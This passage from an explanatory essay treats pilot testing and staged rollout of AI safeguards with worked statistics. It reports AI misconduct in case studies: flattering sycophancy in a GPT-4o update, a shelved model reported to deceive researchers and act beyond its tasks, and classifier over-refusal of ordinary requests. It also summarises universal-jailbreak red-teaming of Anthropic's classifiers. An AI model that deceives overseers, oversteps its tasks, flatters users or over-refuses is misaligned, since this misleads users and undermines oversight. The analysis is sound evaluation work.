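value of sample information = average of (best expected payoff after each possible result) − best expected payoff now

In the example this is 6.8 − 4, or 2.8 units a day. The most any test could be worth is 8 − 4, or 4 units a day, because with a perfect test the team would gain 10 units with probability 0.8 and never lose anything.

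A test has no value for a decision if every result would lead to the same choice. In the example, rollout makes sense when the safeguard has more than a two-thirds chance of working. A team that starts out more than 95% confident that it works would roll out even after a failed test, and a team that starts below 18% wouldn't roll out even after a pass. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that can check whether a plan still fits the situation. A check is valuable only if the agent's beliefs fall on both sides of the point where the decision changes, so greater uncertainty doesn't always make checking more valuable.

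When beliefs about the effect follow a normal distribution, the value has a simple formula. Let μ be the current expected net benefit and s the standard deviation of the change that the next test will make to it. Then

value = s × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))], where z = |μ|/s

and φ and Φ are the height of the standard bell curve at z and the area to its left. In the pilot, suppose the over-refusal is as costly as 4 points of harm. The expected net benefit is then about 1.8 points, meaning 1.8 harmful responses prevented per 100 requests like those in the pilot. The table treats trials as independent.

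| Further trials per arm | Value of the result | Days of use needed afterwards to repay a 10-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.09 points | 210 |
| 160 | 0.32 points | 57 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 points | 27 |

Repeating the pilot at the same size is rarely worth a delay, because another 40 trials per arm would seldom change the decision. Running four times as many extra trials is worth nearly four times as much, although one would usually expect diminishing returns.

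A team that considers only the next small test can also stop too early. In the two-state example, a single test with 65% accuracy has no value because it can't change the decision. Even after a failure, the safeguard would have a 68% chance of working, just above the two-thirds threshold. But two failures would lower the chance to 54% and change the decision, so a pair of tests is worth about 0.7 units a day.

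So the team has to compare stopping now with the best plan for continuing. Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, prove that the best policy is to stop exactly when the value of stopping is at least the expected value of continuing. They measure value as the information gained from experiments minus their cost, but the comparison has the same form when the payoff is prevented harm. In one of their examples, a fixed threshold ended one series of experiments before its most useful results and let another run past its best stopping point.

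Information also has no value if nobody acts on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm that evaluated its AI agent every two weeks but changed the production system only three times. The firm therefore seems to have found more problems than it fixed, although it may have bundled many fixes into each release. A team with a long queue of known problems may prevent more harm by fixing them than by running another test.

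Sometimes the best response to a result is to apply the intervention more selectively. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomly applied checks during a fairly small number of agent runs. The effect of a check varied substantially with the agent's action and situation. A team with such data could check only the riskiest actions without slowing down the rest.

### Starting with some of the users

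The choice between waiting and rolling out changes if the team can withdraw the safeguard later. The team could then give the safeguard to a share f of users during the ten-day test, and extend or withdraw it depending on the result. It would gain an average of 4f units a day during the test.

| Share of users during the test | Horizon above which testing beats a permanent rollout |
|---|---|
| None | 24 days |
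| 10% | 23 days |
| 50% | 17 days |
| All | 10 days |

If a safeguard can be withdrawn immediately and without any downside, the best choice on average is to give it to everyone while the test runs. Nothing is lost by waiting for the result, so the test is worth running whenever the safeguard would be used for longer than the test lasts.

Withdrawal usually causes some loss, because users and other software come to depend on the new behaviour. The team has a 26% chance of having to withdraw after a failed test. If withdrawing from everyone would lose more than about 154 units, the expected loss from withdrawal exceeds the 40 units gained during the test, and the team should wait. Withdrawal also can't undo some harms. For example, removing a safeguard won't help a patient who has already gone without urgent information because the assistant refused to give it. The 20-unit loss has to include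 such harms, even if the software is easy to change back.

A partial rollout can also make sense when a full one doesn't. If the safeguard has only a 60% chance of working, rolling it out loses 2 units a day on average. Trying it on 10% of users for ten days would lose 2 units in total. If that trial were as accurate as the test above, the option to roll out after a pass would then be worth 4.6 units a day. The calculation leaves out whether it is acceptable to expose people, without their consent, to a change that is expected to make things worse on average.

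### The medical argument against judging efficacy from pilots

Many medical researchers think a pilot shouldn't be used to decide whether a treatment works. *Pilot Studies*, guidance from the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health, limits pilots to the question "Can I do this?" Researchers check whether they can recruit patients, keep them in the study and deliver the treatment as planned. They set benchmarks in advance, for example that 70% of participants in each arm attend at least 8 of 12 sessions. The guidance advises against significance tests.

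For an AI safeguard, the equivalent checks are whether the scenarios provoke any harm in the control arm, whether graders agree, and whether the safeguard runs fast enough for real use.

NCCIH gives two reasons for testing efficacy in a larger study instead of a pilot. Researchers may not yet know how to deliver the treatment properly, so a poor result may reflect the delivery. Pilot samples are also too small to measure efficacy reliably. Suppose a team decides to proceed whenever 40 trials per arm show the harm rate falling by at least 10 percentage points. If the true harm rate without the safeguard is 20%, a safeguard with no effect would pass about 16% of the time, and one that lowers the rate to 5% would fail about 19% of the time.

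Using an interval instead of the raw difference doesn't solve the problem. If the team requires the whole interval to lie above 10 points, almost no small pilot will pass. If it only requires the interval to include 10 points, a smaller pilot can have a better chance of passing because its interval is wider.

The guidance also warns against using the pilot's estimate to plan the size of the follow-up study. A follow-up designed to detect a 15-point reduction needs about 75 trials per arm. If the true reduction is 6 points, from 20% to 14%, a study of that size has only about a one-in-six chance of detecting it. Detecting it reliably would take about 600 trials per arm. NCCIH advises researchers to plan instead around the smallest effect that would matter to patients and clinicians.

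This advice suits a field where a larger trial normally follows and patients receive standard care in the meantime. Many AI teams have neither the budget nor the time for a larger trial. If they ignore the pilot's outcomes, they must still choose, with less information, between adopting the safeguard and leaving the system without it.

Medicine also has small studies that do assess efficacy. *Bayesian design and analysis of external pilot trials for complex interventions* (Wilson, Wason and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes pilots, which test whether a larger trial is feasible, from phase II trials, which look for signs that a treatment works. Most studies that AI teams call pilots are closer to phase II trials. The medical argument is a good reason not to take the raw estimate at face value, but it doesn't rule out considering that estimate alongside prior evidence and the consequences of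 each error.

### Stop, modify or proceed

Medical pilots often use a traffic-light system, in which red means stop, amber means proceed after changes, and green means proceed as planned. Researchers usually set the thresholds for each colour without working out how often those thresholds lead to mistakes. Wilson and colleagues instead choose the colour with the lowest expected loss.

They assign a loss to each of three errors: c₁ for going on to a trial that can't succeed, c₂ for losing a promising intervention, and c₃ for making unnecessary changes. The total loss depends on the decision and the truth.

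| Decision | Truth: should stop | Truth: needs changes | Truth: ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | c₂ | c₂ |
| Modify | c₁ + c₃ | 0 | c₃ |
| Proceed | c₁ | c₁ + c₂ | 0 |

Proceeding without necessary changes counts as two errors because the trial fails and the intervention is lost with it. (The paper's formulas for expected loss swap c₂ and c₃, but its table of losses is consistent with the definitions.)

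Suppose a pilot leaves a 15% chance that a safeguard is useless, a 45% chance that it works but needs rewording to reduce over-refusal, and a 40% chance that it is ready. With costs of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the expected loss is 0.51 for stopping, 0.10 for rewording the safeguard and 0.45 for rolling it out as it is. Rewording has the lowest expected loss, so the team should do that. If there were only a 5% chance that the safeguard needed rewording and an 80% chance that it was ready, rolling it out would be the best choice.

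People find it hard to say directly how much weight each error should get. The researchers suggest simulating many pilots, calculating how often each set of weights would lead to each error, and choosing the set with the most acceptable balance of errors. They illustrate this with a pilot of child psychotherapy that planned to recruit 60 pairs of carers and children. The main trial would be feasible if at least 80% of pairs stayed in the study and at least 70% of those offered the therapy followed it. Before the pilot, the chance that both conditions held was 28%.

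If wrongly stopping is four times as bad as wrongly proceeding, the team should proceed when the probability of feasibility is above 0.2. In the simulations, a team following this rule would proceed to an infeasible trial after 19% of all pilots and abandon a feasible one after 5%. The abandoned trials would be about 18% of the feasible ones.

A second example, a pilot in 12 care homes, shows how a small sample limits the options. One set of weights for the possible errors gave about an 11% chance of proceeding to an infeasible trial and an 11% chance of discarding a promising intervention. Another set lowered the first chance to 2% but raised the second to 39%.

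### Increasing exposure in stages

Software companies often combine testing with gradual rollout. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system designed at Uber. In its example, a new feature reaches 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone. Until the last stage, the system compares users who have the feature with a control group of the same size. A sequential test runs throughout and alerts the developers if it detects a problem, so that they can withdraw the feature.

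Restricting the share of users at each stage limits the damage, but it also limits what the team can learn. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 independent conversations a day and refuses 2% of harmless requests without the safeguard. The table shows the smallest increase in that rate that a team would have an 80% chance of detecting at each stage, using an ordinary test at the end of one day. With a sequential test, the increase would have to be somewhat larger to be detected as often.

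| Share of users | Conversations per arm | Detectable rise in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 2.2 points |
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 20,000 | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.3 points |
| 100% | No control group | No direct comparison |

A fixed daily schedule would therefore have a fair chance of moving past the 1% stage without detecting that over-refusal had doubled to 4%. Zhao and colleagues also offer a schedule that waits until the test has enough power, and another that sets exposure according to the estimated risk. A simple version of the risk-based approach can be applied to the safeguard that loses 20 units a day at full rollout if it doesn't work. If the team accepts an expected loss of 0.4 units a day, it can expose 10% of users when the chance of failure is 20%. After a pass in the 90%-accurate test, the chance of failure falls to 2.7% and the limit rises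 to 74%.

Before each stage, the team should decide how much data it needs to continue and which results would make it go back. If leaving some users without the safeguard is acceptable, the team should also keep a small control group after the final stage. Without one, it can't separate the safeguard's effect from the effects of later changes in users or the model.

Uber's test checks whether a feature is making things worse. Passing it doesn't show that the feature helps, so a useless safeguard with no side effects would reach every user. The test can also miss rare harms, because even a full day at 50% rollout may contain too few of them for a comparison.

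### How past safe operation supports further use

For a severe but rare harm, the only evidence from live use may be that it hasn't happened yet. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much further operation such a record can justify, using autonomous vehicles as their example.

Suppose there is a prior probability P that the system will never cause an accident. If it can cause one, let x be the probability that it would still have got through its past operation without an accident. For a future period k times as long as the past one, the probability of continued safety is

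[P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

Nobody knows x, so Bishop and colleagues use the value that makes the probability of continued safety lowest. That value is intermediate, because a very dangerous system would probably have failed already and a very safe one is unlikely to fail soon. With P at 0.92 and k at 5, the worst value of x is about 0.7, which gives a 95% probability of continued safety.

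| Prior probability that the system never causes an accident | Future operation with 95% confidence, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.72 | 0.5 |
| 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.88 | 2 |
| 0.92 | 5 |

These multiples apply to the amount of use, so a system reaches them in fewer days as its use grows. If an AI system runs safely for ten days with 1% of users and the multiple is five, the record supports 50 more days at 1%, ten days at 5%, or two and a half days at 20%. If the ten days at 5% are also safe, the combined record supports 15 days at 20%.

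Bishop and colleagues found the same pattern for vehicle fleets. If a fleet grows steadily from nothing, it will add five times its past use in only 1.45 times the time it has already run. In one example, five vehicles ran for two years before production began at ten vehicles a month, and the period covered by 95% confidence dropped to 10 months. When production instead started at three vehicles a month and rose to ten a month after a year, the period never fell below 15.4 months.

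The method depends heavily on the prior, and few people would give a language model a 92% chance of never causing a particular harm. For a short period, a very low accident rate gives almost the same result as a rate of zero, so the calculation can still be useful. But the team needs independent reasons for its confidence, such as extensive earlier testing. Strigini (2025) shows how much a small doubt matters. If an analysis puts the risk at one in ten million per mission, but has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is one in a hundred, the overall risk is about one in a thousand.

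The calculation also assumes that accidents are independent and that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Evidence from one setting is weaker when applied to another. In a numerical example for autonomous vehicles, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that 1,000 safe driving scenarios in one setting are worth about 120 in another. A team that updates its model between stages should similarly discount its earlier results, although no one has established by how much for AI safeguards.

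Poor records can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides when a vehicle should intervene. They show that if the records count failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms, even an analysis meant to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A team monitoring a safeguard should therefore log missed harms and needless refusals separately. When the safeguard blocks a response, someone also has to judge whether the response would have been harmful, because nobody sees what would have followed.

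### When the developer tests and someone else approves

These calculations assume that the decision-maker counts all the harms and benefits. A developer may bear only part of the harm. In the two-state example, suppose the developer counts the full gain of 10 units but only 5 of the 20 units lost if the safeguard fails. Immediate rollout then looks worth 7 units a day, and rollout after the test 7.1. The ten-day test would make up for its delay after about 710 days of use, compared with 24 days when all the harm is counted. An approver who is blamed for harmful products but not for delays can be biased toward delay.

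*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a developer who pays for trials and a regulator who decides on approval. After each trial, the developer reports the result and the regulator updates an e-process. The regulator approves the product when the e-process reaches 20, which keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%. Otherwise, the developer can run another trial or give up. If the product succeeds, the regulator repays a share of the trial costs.

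In the simulation, an antibiotic works for 65% of patients, and the regulator requires more than 50%. The developer doesn't know how good the drug is and can run up to four trials of 200 patients each. Each trial costs $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient, and approval is worth $240 million to the developer. Four full trials would cost about $248 million, which is more than approval is worth, so a developer with disappointing early results may give up on a drug that works.

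If approval is worth $2 billion to society, the best subsidy is 10.8% of the trial costs. It makes the developer about 22% less likely to give up and raises the net benefit to society by about 5.5%. Letting the developer test in stages has a larger effect. The subsidised sequential design raises the benefit by 50–60% compared with an unsubsidised single trial of up to 800 patients, and by more than 35% compared with the same trial with the best subsidy.

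High trial costs also discourage developers from submitting products they know to be useless. A useless antibiotic has at most a 5% chance of approval, so it would bring in at most $12 million on average, far less than one trial costs. AI evaluations can be too cheap to have this effect. A developer could run 14 separate pilots of a useless safeguard, each with a 5% false positive rate, and have about an even chance of at least one success to show the approver.

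This problem doesn't arise in the model, which assumes that the regulator sees every result and combines them all in one e-process. An AI approver would have to enforce that condition, for example by requiring developers to register each pilot before it starts and report it whatever the outcome. The approver could also run the final test itself on scenarios the developer hasn't seen, which would make it harder to tune a safeguard to the test.

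## How pilot evidence was used in actual rollouts

Anthropic has published enough about several stages of one safeguard's development for outsiders to redo much of the arithmetic. OpenAI has described a launch it had to reverse, and Utah has published terms under which an AI system may prescribe acne treatments.

### A prototype that refused too much

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI filters that screen users' prompts and the model's answers, and block material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their main target is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets a model to answer most of the dangerous questions in a field.

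In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave outside red teamers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One had seemed to, but the researchers excluded it because they traced it to a software fault that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of the filter, but the same result would have been a failure in a test of the whole system.

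The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic revised it instead of deploying it.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each hour were an independent trial, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. But the hours are not independent, because red teamers learn from their failures and some are far more skilled than others.

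Independence matters even more in the paper's illustration of the filters' effect. Sharma and colleagues imagine an attacker who needs help with 50 consecutive steps. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer and a 40% chance of getting a partial one, figures based on the most successful red teamer. A detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing the step, and a partial one gives 50%. If the steps are independent, the filters make success tens of thousands of times less likely than with an unprotected model. If instead one strategy gets either detailed answers at every step or partial answers at every step, the filters reduce the chance of success only by a factor of about 1.7. A universal jailbreak is close to the second case. The researchers call this calculation illustrative and list independence among its simplifications.

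### The revised version

For the next version, the researchers used a smaller model for the filters, wrote a new list of forbidden and permitted topics that covered only chemical weapons, and changed the blocking thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in automated tests of this version, 86% of 10,000 synthetic attack prompts succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them.

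Chance can't explain a fall that large. The attacks all targeted the same ten questions, so they were far from independent. Even with a correlation of 0.3 between attacks on the same question, which would reduce the 10,000 prompts to an effective sample size of about 33, the fall would be more than 11 standard errors.

The 86% and 4.4% figures come from tests on a collection of known attacks. Sharma and colleagues kept only prompts that worked on a model with no safety training, and they set the filters' thresholds to block as many of the attacks in their dataset as possible while limiting refusals of harmless requests. The figures don't measure how the system performs against a person who can see which attempts fail and try something else, and no human red team had yet attacked this version. The results from 4,720 hours of red teaming on the prototype didn't apply to it because so much of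 the system had changed.

### A rise in refusals that was "not significant"

The revised filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or 19 extra refusals. Anthropic reported that this increase was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the filters caused no extra refusals.

Anthropic calculated a separate error bar for each version's refusal rate. If the model refused 2% of conversations without the filters, treating the two versions as separate samples would give a 95% interval of −0.2 to 1.0 percentage points for the change (p = 0.19). The data would be as compatible with a rise of 0.76 points as with no change. Such a test would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true rise of 0.38 points. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 23,000 conversations per version.

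To show that a side effect is negligible, a team has to choose the largest rise it would accept and check that the whole interval lies below that limit. If the limit is 0.5 points, an interval that extends to 1.0 fails.

The test may also have been the wrong one. Filters that only block text can add refusals but not remove them. If both versions handled the same 5,000 conversations and the model gave the same answers, 19 conversations changed from answered to refused and none changed the other way. McNemar's exact test then gives a p-value of about 0.000004, and the rise has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. If so, the rise was real but small. At a million conversations a day, it would mean about 3,800 extra refusals daily.

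Chemists would also notice blocking that most users never encounter, which the average doesn't show. Of 1,000 conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6% and the filters blocked another 3.4%. On a set of very difficult chemistry questions, the filters wrongly blocked 26%.

### Five days without a failure

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the revised version in a week-long test with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least one question, with more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort between them. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

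If the test had ended after five days, the filters would have appeared to pass. One success was enough to disprove the claim that they stopped every universal jailbreak, whereas failed attempts could only have made such a jailbreak seem rarer. The result was also consistent with the earlier red teaming. If people found a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, a test of 4,720 hours would still find none 28% of the time.

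The public test was in some ways easier for attackers than real use would be. An automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in real use it could fix weaknesses as they appeared. This made the result easier to interpret, because every participant attacked the same system.

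### The successor and its silent run

Anthropic then tested several new designs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The intervals in this table treat attempts as independent.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval | Live traffic refused |
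|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter followed by a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single event, and its interval includes the previous generation's 1.9. An exact comparison of the two gives a one-sided p-value of 0.15. The estimate is imprecise despite nearly 200,000 attempts because, for a rare event, the number of events matters more than the number of attempts. The questions, payments and underlying model also changed between some of these tests. The final system may well be the most robust of the four, and there are good engineering reasons to expect it, but the counts alone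 don't establish that.

Results also depend on who the attackers are. For the third system, nobody in the paid programme found a jailbreak that made it answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The evidence about refusals is much better. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system silently on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what it would have blocked. It flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 queries would produce only two or three flags, too few to estimate the rate well. A silent run also preserves the answers that the filter would have blocked, so reviewers can check whether they were harmful. But, like deployment simulation, it can't show how users would have reacted to being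 blocked.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The two filters covered different topics and used different thresholds, and the figures measure slightly different things. The 0.38% is a rise in the total refusal rate, while the 0.05% is the share of traffic that the filter flagged. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the previous generation, the drop is about 32%. The two intermediate designs refused even less than the final system, but Anthropic preferred the final system partly because it needed far less compute to run.

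### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests. The offline evaluations, which covered skills such as mathematics and coding as well as general chat and personality, mostly looked good. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'. Those who got the new model seemed to like it, though OpenAI doesn't say how many there were. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy.

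OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user results. The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would not have prevented this, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Suppose the sycophantic model raised the share of approving ratings from 60% to 63%. With 1,000 ratings per version, the difference would be 1.4 standard errors. With 100,000, it would be about 14, and the case for launching would have looked overwhelming. The larger sample would have made the estimate of approval more precise, but the test still would not have measured whether the answers were good for the people who received them.

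OpenAI's GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. A model trained to win approval is likely to do well on a test of approval, whatever else has changed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A small test that measured the right outcome could have been far more useful. In Keough's audit of Gemini models, a short instruction changed average sycophancy by about one point on a five-point scale. If responses varied about as much as in that audit, a change that large would be about five standard errors in a test with 40 independent prompts per arm. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the GPT-4o update, so the update's effect on sycophancy may have been harder to detect.

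The testers' unease was also evidence, though it wasn't quantified. Suppose the team had given the update a 10% chance of being seriously harmful. If a sycophantic update is as likely to please users as a good one, the A/B result doesn't change that estimate. If testers are three times as likely to feel uneasy about a harmful update as about a harmless one, their unease raises it to 25%. These figures are invented, but a 25% chance of serious harm would justify investigating the testers' concern with a short test before releasing the update to 500 million weekly users.

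OpenAI had also tested several of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It initially thought that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. The final tests did cover the combined model, so they missed the problem because of what they measured.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy to its launch evaluations and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also proposed an opt-in trial phase, which is more likely than the sycophancy check to catch new kinds of failure because users can report problems that nobody thought to measure.

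### Utah's three stages of physician review

Utah is using the number of patients treated to decide how closely physicians supervise an AI system. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

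Suppose the reviewers find no errors at all. If patients are independent and the reviewers miss nothing, the results would support the following conclusions.

| Patients without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Chance of this result if 1% of prescriptions are wrong | Chance of this result if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% |

If the AI made no mistakes with the first 100 patients, that would be strong evidence that its error rate is below one in ten. It could still write about 12 wrong prescriptions for the next 400 patients, who would receive them before a physician reviewed them. That may be an acceptable risk for a short list of acne treatments applied to the skin, but the same result would be poor support for letting an AI prescribe a drug that could kill someone.

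The upper limits on the error rate are higher if reviewers miss errors, and a physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may be inclined to agree with it. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and find none in 500 patients, the upper limit is about 0.75%. The last stage provides evidence slowly. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week, they would need 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error from a system that was wrong 1% of the time.

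A patient count works as a criterion for moving to the next stage only if the programme also sets a maximum number of errors. The clauses on activities and safeguards in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) set no such limit. They require the company to follow the testing and oversight methods in its own proposal, attached as Schedule B, so any error limit would have to appear there. A simple rule would be to continue only if the AI makes at most one error in the first 100 patients. An AI with a 5% error rate would pass about 4% of the time, and one with a 0.5% error rate would pass 91% of the time.

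The agreement addresses some of the incentives that arise when a developer tests its own product. The company can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output, so it has to take more of the possible losses into account. The agreement also provides for outside auditors and statistical validation. It lasts 12 months, and under its terms Utah's permission is not an endorsement.

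An earlier Utah pilot of Doctronic's AI, which renews existing prescriptions, illustrates how far test cases can differ from real use. *Prescription Refills by AI?* cites company data in which the AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. If those cases were independent, the true disagreement rate was likely between about 0.2% and 2%. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months of the live pilot.

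Choosing a treatment in urgent care is a different task from deciding whether to renew a prescription, and the AI isn't always wrong when it disagrees with a physician, so the fall from 99.2% to 91% doesn't mean that the AI got worse. But the narrow interval from 500 cases of one task was a poor guide to agreement on the other. The live sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it. The state has since started an independent review.

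Doctronic's pilot has longer stages than Nolla's. Physicians review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. An error-free run through both stages would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.24%. The longer stages make sense because the pilot's 192 drugs include treatments for diabetes and high blood pressure, where a mistake can do more harm than one in choosing an acne cream.

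### A release that test results stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

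The public accounts describe these kinds of behaviour but don't give the number of trials, the rates or a comparison with the model already on sale. OpenAI also hasn't said what standard the model had to meet, or whether it set that standard before seeing the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model failed by a wide margin or narrowly missed a strict standard.

The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release because of safety tests. Because the model never reached the public, we can't check those tests against real use. The GPT-4o update was easier to learn from, because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT and the mistake became obvious within days.
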